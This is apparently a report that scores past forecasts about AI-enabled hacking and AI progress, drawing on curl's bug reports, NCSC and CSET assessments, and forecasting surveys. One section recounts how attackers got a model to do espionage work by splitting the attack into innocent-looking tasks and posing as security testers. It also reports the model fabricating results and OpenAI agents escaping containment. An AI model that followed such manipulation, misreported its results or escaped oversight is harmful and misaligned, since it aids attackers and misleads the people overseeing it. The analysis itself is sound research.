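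Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, disagreed that the model broke the trend once you account for the time that had passed and the model's greater size. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI measured how far the model was from the trend line and Mowshowitz was explaining that distance.

### What happened to curl's inbox

The best continuous record of AI's skill at finding software flaws comes from curl, a free, open-source program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. For years, the project paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities.

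In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, complained about people who submitted language model output as vulnerability reports in the hope of a reward. Of the 415 reports curl had received under its reward scheme, 64 (15%) were real vulnerabilities and 77 were ordinary bugs or similar. The new AI-written reports took longer to dismiss because they looked competent. He checked the same code three times for a flaw described in one of them, but the flaw wasn't there.

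In the same post, Stenberg strongly suspected that more AI-generated rubbish was coming, and he was convinced that AI tools would appear that worked "at least part of the time". Both happened, in that order, but he gave no dates, so neither forecast can be scored.

Worthless bug reports to curl peaked in 2025. That May, Stenberg said that curl had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help" (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025), and he began immediately banning people who submitted AI slop. By July, about 20% of submissions were AI slop and only about 5% of the year's reports had identified real vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). At about two reports a week, that is two or three real vulnerabilities in half a year. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours.

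Better tools arrived within months. Between roughly the late summer of 2025 and May 2026, AI analysers from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. For a while, curl received both good and bad AI reports, which Stenberg described as "the worst and the best" in the abstract of the conference talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI*. Much of the difference was in how people used the models. People looking for quick money submitted whatever the models produced, while the specialist companies had systems that checked their findings first.

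By April 2026 reports from strangers had improved too. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Stenberg describing a flood of ordinary security reports, "Many of them really good". In late May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to the *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and the maintainers later refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. In less than a year, the improvement showed that the complaints of 2025 were not evidence of a lasting limit on AI, and Stenberg had not read them that way.

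Stenberg was less impressed by Mythos. In May 2026 someone with access ran the model over curl's 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded in a post that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that the model was at best slightly better than earlier tools, but he also called AI analysers significantly better than any traditional ones.

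Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, so the single flaw did not mean that few were left. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) credits AISLE with six of the 18. Around the same time, a Trail of Bits security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on the code and identified 22 issues, of which curl accepted one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

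So one pass with Mythos missed most of the flaws that other people found within weeks. This supports Stenberg's view that Mythos was no great leap in finding flaws. It also fits Epoch AI's conclusion, because Epoch saw the jump in writing exploits, which the curl scan didn't test. But curl is only one project, its code is unusually well tested, and earlier AI tools had already removed the easier bugs.

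In November Anthropic scanned curl again, this time through a free service for open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts on its 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. Tools of this kind had mostly wasted the maintainers' time 18 months earlier. The scanner was good at finding errors in the code but poor at judging which ones mattered. Stenberg thinks human reporters have the same trouble, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the bugs involved combinations of options that no user is likely to try.

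By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with roughly 170 in all earlier years combined, based on the project's published counts. Every report in recent months had involved AI to some extent. Most of the flaws were minor, but in October Stenberg (2026) announced one of high severity, the first since 2023. He didn't say who or what had found it. Far more people were searching than before, so the 81 reflect that effort as well as the models' skill.

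### Is AI superhuman at hacking yet?

In spring 2026 Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, made a much shorter-range forecast than Steinhardt's. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) predicted that within a few months a substantial share of important vulnerability research, "maybe even most of it", would consist of pointing an agent at some code and asking for zero-days. He had been impressed by a team at Anthropic that used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws.

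He wrote too late to be included in the table below, but he was right about curl, where AI was involved in every report by the autumn. It is unclear how much of the most valuable research has changed in the same way, because the people who do it rarely publish their methods.

Ptacek asked veteran researchers about his forecast, and none disagreed with its direction. One thought that layers of defence would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. Another, whom Ptacek called the smartest vulnerability researcher he knew, expected agents to be limited to variations on documented techniques. The Zero Energy result is some evidence against both views, since AISI had hardened that network and the models did original research to get through it. The first researcher could still be right, because real defenders also watch their networks and respond to attacks.

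Steinhardt's forecast is for 2030. AI is very probably already superhuman if that means finding more flaws in a week than any person could, but curl's maintainers have evidence from November that it isn't yet better than the best experts at every part of the job. Steinhardt expected this kind of unevenness, with models far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. His guess that models would manage several days' worth of human work before someone had to redirect them is already close to true, at least for software tasks, where the best 50% horizon is about a working week. His forecast so far looks more likely to be too cautious than too bold.

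| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Steinhardt | AI is superhuman at hacking (median bet) | 2030 | Solved AISI's hardest range in late 2026, but judges the importance of flaws poorly | Not yet due |
| January 2024 | Stenberg | More worthless AI-written bug reports will come | None | About 20% of curl's reports by mid-2025; nearly gone since spring 2026 | Cannot be scored |
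| January 2024 | Stenberg | AI tools that find real flaws will appear | None | 200 to 300 fixes in curl by May 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| From April 2024 | Readers who took Rohlf's "can not" as lasting | Agents can't exploit one-day flaws on their own | None | Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches in 2026 | Too skeptical |
| October 2025 | Schneier, Adkins and Evron | AI will eventually excel at speed, scale, scope and sophistication | None | Sharp gains from April 2026 | Cannot be scored |
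| From November 2025 | Anyone extending AISI's trend | Hacking time horizons keep doubling every 8 months | None | 4.7 months by February 2026, then faster | Too skeptical |

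## Were predictions about AI-enabled attacks right?

A flaw in a program does no damage until somebody attacks it, so forecasters had to judge both what AI could do and what criminals and governments would bother to do with it. Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) started with the attackers' choices in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

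### What CSET expected in 2020

The CSET researchers thought attackers would use machine learning less than many people expected, because ordinary automation already worked so well. In 2017, for example, Russia's NotPetya program spread itself through thousands of networks using only a common password-stealing tool and a vulnerability that was already public. It caused billions of dollars of damage.

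They also saw two practical obstacles. Few people understood both machine learning and hacking. And an attacker who wanted to train a system on a company's emails or network traffic would first have to break into the company, and would then have little need for the system.

Both obstacles depended on attackers having to train their own systems. Once ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they could use a model that a company had already trained on public text and code. Buchanan and colleagues had written that their expectation might change if machine learning became more accessible. By January 2024, Britain's NCSC judged that every type of attacker was already using AI to some degree, so the expectation held for about three years at most. The prediction can't be scored, though, because "less than many expect" has no number or date.

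Their second forecast was that AI would help phishing first. In spearphishing, an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person, and in 2020 attackers still did most of it by hand. One early sign was a Copenhagen researcher's program that wrote tweets to politically active users before the 2018 US elections. By the time Twitter suspended the account, 20% of the people it had contacted directly had clicked on its harmless link. In 2019 a criminal used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000.

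This forecast was about the order of events, so it didn't need a date, and it was right. When Guo and colleagues graded attacks in 2025, phishing and deepfakes were in large-scale use, while AI-written exploits appeared mostly in research papers.

The CSET researchers were partly right about the longer run. They expected most from reinforcement learning, and imagined an agent that practised on simulated networks until it could find its own way from one machine to the next. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed in 2026 that AI could do this. But the systems were general-purpose language models, trained partly by reinforcement learning. The researchers had treated language models separately and expected them to help mainly with deceiving people.

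They also thought powerful states would gain most, because those states could afford the data and experts. They warned that novices might eventually get easy-to-use tools, which had happened by 2026.

### What the NCSC expected in 2024

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast is easier to grade. It covered the next two years, used the British scale of probability words, and estimated separately how much each type of attacker would gain. It rated these gains, from smallest to largest, as "minimal", "moderate", plain "uplift" or "significant".

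| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novices, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
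| Moving from machine to machine | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts' broadest judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. Within a year NCSC said criminals were using AI to do this, but that is weak evidence because NCSC was assessing its own forecast. The agency handled 371 incidents in one year, 430 in the next and 429 in the year to August 2025. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reports that the number of "nationally significant" incidents rose from 89 to 204 in the last of those years. These counts don't show which attacks would have happened without AI. The judgement is probably correct, but it can't be scored because nobody outside NCSC can check it.

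The judgement that AI would almost certainly make researching and deceiving victims more effective was right. Two others deserve a closer look.

**Advanced uses.** The analysts thought more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". They were right, as the first well-documented case of an AI agent carrying out most of a real espionage campaign dates from September 2025. If "unlikely" is read as 30%, the Brier penalty is only 0.09. The margin may have been narrow. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes attackers using malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs, and dates this shift to within the previous year. States may also have done more in secret.

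They added that sophisticated uses would "highly likely" be restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources. The September 2025 attackers had expertise and resources, but they used a commercial model, so the training data that the analysts called crucial mattered much less.

**Stolen data.** The analysts expected attackers to analyse stolen data faster and to train AI models on it. An older case from the CSET study shows why faster analysis matters. Chinese hackers broke into the networks holding the plans for the C-17, an American military cargo plane. They couldn't copy everything without raising suspicion and didn't know which files were important, so they had to send lists of thousands of file names to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth taking. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did this kind of sorting. It is much harder to tell whether attackers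 also train models on stolen files, since they would do that on their own computers.

The assessment is least consistent on malware, exploits and moving between machines. According to the text, it was highly likely that any limited gain would go only to already capable attackers. But the table lists a moderate gain in malware and exploits for novices, more than for organised crime. The table may refer to simple malware and the text to advanced work, but the analysts didn't say so.

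Later evidence favours the table. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated AI agents, and no longer in technical skill. The percentage covers only attackers Anthropic caught, so it can't be applied to attackers in general, and it doesn't measure how much they gained from using AI.

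The analysts underestimated how much AI would help attackers move between machines. They expected minimal gains even for the most capable states until early 2026, but Claude did most of this work for a state-backed group four months earlier.

The assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and the analysts warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and zero-days. That caveat was in the first published version, so it counts in their favour. But their glossary defines transformative AI as a system that transforms society, such as artificial general intelligence, and nothing of that kind arrived by January 2026. The models improved steadily and quickly, which the assumption doesn't cover, so the forecast has to be scored as it stands.

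### Claude as a spy's assistant

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

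The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person accounted for at most about a seventh of the total time.

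Those minutes don't include the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but said it was "not fully automatic". Claude also made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

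Several security practitioners were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and existing tools could detect them.

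Beaumont's point about transparency was fair. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately, but that doesn't help outsiders check the story. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really accelerated. Fast network scanning, for example, isn't evidence that AI helped, because a script can also scan a network quickly.

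The group's use of off-the-shelf techniques is a weaker reason to dismiss the case. Anthropic agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and the NCSC had predicted that AI would improve existing techniques before it created new ones. If ordinary tools are enough, more people can also copy the method.

The attackers' method partly answers Tentler's objection. They needed no special access, because anyone can break a task into innocent-looking pieces and claim to be a tester. His statement was about a single event and Card's was about Anthropic's motives, so neither is a forecast and neither gets a verdict. But readers who concluded that AI agents wouldn't do most of the work in real break-ins were too skeptical, as events over the following year showed.

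### Attacks in 2026 and the NCSC's second forecast

In May 2025, four months before Anthropic detected the campaign, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the agency's emphasis from deception to software flaws. It said the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers find and use zero-days if they were skilled enough to adapt models or build their own. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which is too general to score as right or wrong but was good advice.

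The first public example of such a zero-day came a year later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were planning to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but an attacker still needed a valid password, which limited the danger. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit on anyone.

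Google had high confidence that the criminals found and exploited the flaw with the help of an AI model, although not its own Gemini. The evidence was the script, which had textbook formatting, unusually thorough explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. These features are strong evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

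The type of flaw does fit, though. A developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Using such an exception doesn't crash anything, so fuzzers, which bombard programs with inputs and watch for failures, would probably miss it. A language model can compare what code is meant to do with what it does. In 2020 the CSET researchers correctly expected machine learning to help find flaws, but they wrongly thought it would do so mostly by improving fuzzers.

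Attackers' methods also became more automated in 2026. Google found a group with suspected links to China using two AI agent systems, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an Asian security platform. This finding is relevant to the argument about the campaign Anthropic reported because Google has its own evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The method of the 2025 campaign had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and public software supplied much of the framework that the Chinese group had to build for itself. Two cases give an idea of the damage:

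- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer did. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

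Anthropic points out that these are the most notable cases, not typical misuse. None of the hacking involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It is also unclear how much AI added, because ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. Microsoft had independently reported that the Russian group infected hotel guests' devices through compromised Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's claim that the operation existed but not its account of how much AI did.

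The NCSC's judgement about zero-days was right, although the criminals in Google's case may not have been skilled enough to adapt or build a model. The NCSC's claim that exploits would be the most significant development is more doubtful. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is AI's effect on the whole attack, because it lets attackers work faster against more targets with fewer people. Its cases support that view, since many began with stolen passwords or phishing.

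The NCSC also thought it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to stay involved. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, though they were not always especially skilled. The closest thing to a counterexample is a July 2026 incident, mentioned in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), in which OpenAI agents escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The NCSC was writing about attacks that people develop on purpose, so this incident doesn't settle the forecast, which remains open until the end of 2027. "Unlikely" stands for a 25 to 35% chance, which now looks low.

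### How much money did victims lose?

The best available total comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), IC3 gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. IC3 counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, out of just over a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses from all online crime.

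AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average, but that doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable, because the mix of crimes is different. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Even among investment scams, AI-related cases made up only about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost.

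The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, because many victims can't tell whether AI wrote the messages they received or produced the voice on the phone. The figures can also overstate AI's effect, since a criminal who used AI to polish an email might have stolen the same money without it. With only one year of data, nobody can identify a trend yet.

Most of the measured harm comes from deception, as CSET and the NCSC both predicted. IC3 figures put combined losses from investment fraud and business email compromise (in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier) at $11.6 billion, compared with $435 million from data breaches at companies. But complaint totals are a poor measure of espionage, because a ministry whose emails were stolen by a foreign government won't report a financial loss, and stolen drone plans have no agreed price.

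### Claims about capability and catastrophe

Some of the boldest claims about hacking are about what a model can do, so nothing definite about victims follows from them. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach "high" hacking ability on its own risk scale. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

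OpenAI expected its next models to "continue on this trajectory". Another gain of 49 points on the same exercise was impossible because it would have taken the score above 100%, but OpenAI's models kept improving on harder tests. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that two of them had taken over its most difficult simulated network. The forecast cannot be scored because it had no date and said only what "could" happen. Even if it had proved entirely correct, hospitals and banks could not have used it to estimate how many more attacks to expect.

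The think-tank report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) also made a prediction that can't be proven wrong. It warned that future AI systems "could" carry out entire attacks at machine speed without people, but gave no probability or date. The NCSC gave both for almost the same question, so its prediction can be tested.

In late 2024 the NCSC suggested that AI would help defenders more than it helped attackers, but it gave no date or measure. Curl's maintainers have fixed hundreds of bugs with AI's help, while the Russian group used it to get past defences faster than defenders could update them. These examples don't show which side AI has helped more. By May 2025 the agency was emphasising a "digital divide" between organisations that keep up with AI and a large number that don't.

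The most serious forecasts concern much larger harms. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including hacking. The experts gave a one-in-five chance that between 2025 and 2030 AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. They thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time.

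If the experts are well calibrated, about two of those 18 risks should occur by 2030. If none did, that would not prove the experts wrong. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be about a 15% chance that none occurred, and a higher chance if the risks were related. The survey became public in July 2026, too late for the table. None of the attacks documented so far comes close to the scale it describes.

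| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Buchanan and colleagues | Attackers will use machine learning less than many expect | None | All types of attacker used AI by January 2024 | Cannot be scored |
| November 2020 | Buchanan and colleagues | Phishing benefits first | None; a claim about order | In large-scale use by 2025, ahead of exploits | Right |
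| November 2020 | Buchanan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning matters most in the longer run | None | Important, but as part of training language models | Partly right |
| November 2020 | Buchanan and colleagues | Powerful states "may" gain most | None | Individuals ran large campaigns by 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| January 2024 | NCSC | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | January 2026 | Serious UK incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown | Cannot be scored |
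| January 2024 | NCSC | AI makes researching and deceiving victims more effective | January 2026 | Large-scale use by 2025 | Right |
| January 2024 | NCSC | Advanced uses unlikely | Before 2025 | First well-documented campaign in September 2025 | Right |
| January 2024 | NCSC | Advanced uses need good training data, expertise and resources | January 2026 | A well-resourced group used a commercial model | Partly right |
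| January 2024 | NCSC | Minimal gains for capable states in moving between machines | January 2026 | Claude did most of this work in September 2025 | Too skeptical |
| Late 2024 | NCSC | AI helps defenders more than attackers | None | Large gains for both | Cannot be scored |
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI improves zero-day attacks by skilled groups | 2027 | Criminals had an AI-developed zero-day exploit by May 2026 | Right |
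| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | 2027 | People still chose targets in 2026 | Not yet due |
| September 2025 | *Tipping the Scales* | AI "could" carry out entire attacks alone | None | Most steps automated by 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| From November 2025 | Readers who dismissed Anthropic's report as hype | AI agents won't do most of the work in real break-ins | None | Many types of attacker used such agents by August 2026 | Too skeptical |
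| December 2025 | OpenAI | Each new model "could" reach a high level of hacking ability | None | Strong gains on harder tests in 2026 | Cannot be scored |

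## Which kinds of forecaster came closest?

Most of the forecasters in the earlier sections chose their own questions. Amodei predicted how much code AI would write, the NCSC predicted what attackers would gain, and Marcus predicted that agents would stay unreliable, so it makes little sense to compare their accuracy. A fair comparison needs several forecasters to answer the same question at about the same time. A few surveys and tournaments have arranged this, but many of their questions are about mathematics, language or money rather than code.

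### Enthusiasts looking one year ahead

The AI Digest survey is the most useful source because hundreds of people predicted coding and hacking benchmark scores that anyone could check a year later. Besides answering the risk-rating questions used as an example earlier, respondents predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would call computers or technology the country's most important problem.

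AI Digest reached most of its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. The respondents chose to take part, so their results don't show how well AI professionals in general, or the public, forecast.

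METR's RE-Bench benchmark has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 means doing as well as the starting code, and 1 means doing as well as an expert's solution. The OSWorld benchmark consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.

| Question | Level shown at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Verdict |
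|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Right |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Right |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Right |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too skeptical |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too skeptical |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too skeptical |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too bullish |

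Three of the five benchmark forecasts were right and the other two were too low, which is surprising because the respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Their worst forecast was on hacking, where the best Cybench score rose by 47 points and the median respondent expected 27. Part of that miss came from an error in the survey. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. But adding 27 points to 45% would still have left the forecast ten points too low.

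Some of these results are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other late-2025 models might have scored higher. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so earlier and later scores are hard to compare. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and with that figure the forecast's error would have exceeded the tolerance by less than a point.

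The revenue miss is the largest, and the outdated starting figure explains only part of it. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They gave 906 ranges across the seven questions in the table, and about 77% contained the result. The share was about 81% for the five benchmarks, almost exactly what a calibrated group would achieve, but 58% for revenue. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so this is a good record. However, only about a third of the people who answered a question gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. The ranges also concern only seven outcomes, and one surprise can make many ranges wrong at once, so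 906 ranges are much weaker evidence than they sound.

### What a forecaster believes about the long run

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2 and higher was better, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

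When someone answered seems to have mattered much more. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% in a day. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. Both groups were the same sort of people, recruited in the same way. The 40% in the table looks accurate because it combines forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high.

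Full-time AI forecasters did well individually. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the places of three staff members among 413 ranked respondents: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Among the 138 people who answered before o3, Kokotajlo came eighth.

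All three were in the top tenth, and they did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern, which rose less than the crowd expected. Each did worst on a benchmark where they expected too much progress, SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. That list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names, so colleagues may have done worse. Still, the *AI 2027* forecasters have a reputation for wild overestimates, which this one-year test against several hundred informed people doesn't support.

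### Superforecasters against subject experts

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments, usually on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether this general skill beats knowledge of AI. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

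Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on the four AI questions:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
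| Score reached on MMLU, the general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because these questions are about mathematics and language, the tournament provides no direct evidence about who best forecast AI coding or hacking.

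Experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, but the experts' 24.6% was also low. Forecasters spread probability over many possible scores, so even a good forecaster would not reach 100% on the three test scores. If the figures are the chances that each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that, and they erred in the same direction every time.

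Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason the gap was so small is that experts were also more optimistic where optimism was wrong. In 2022 the median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

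This makes the experts' advantage on AI harder to interpret. They may have known something about AI that superforecasters didn't, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which was correct for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Four AI questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since the scores on all four rose for much the same reasons.

In the institute's comparison, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse,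 scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile.

### First results from a standing panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month from AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP has included questions about code, which the 2022 tournament did not.

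Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey round held from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question was about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

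A reader objected that the hard section contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The test is crude, since each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. But a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. The institute will count the 33% score either way, so both forecasts will resolve as too skeptical.

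The panelists disagreed widely. The median forecast was 33%, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the forecasts he made as a member of the panel. He had predicted a best score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, well above the average of every group. He reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The institute's figure is 33%, and the two may differ because the benchmark keeps changing its problems, but his forecast was too low by either figure.

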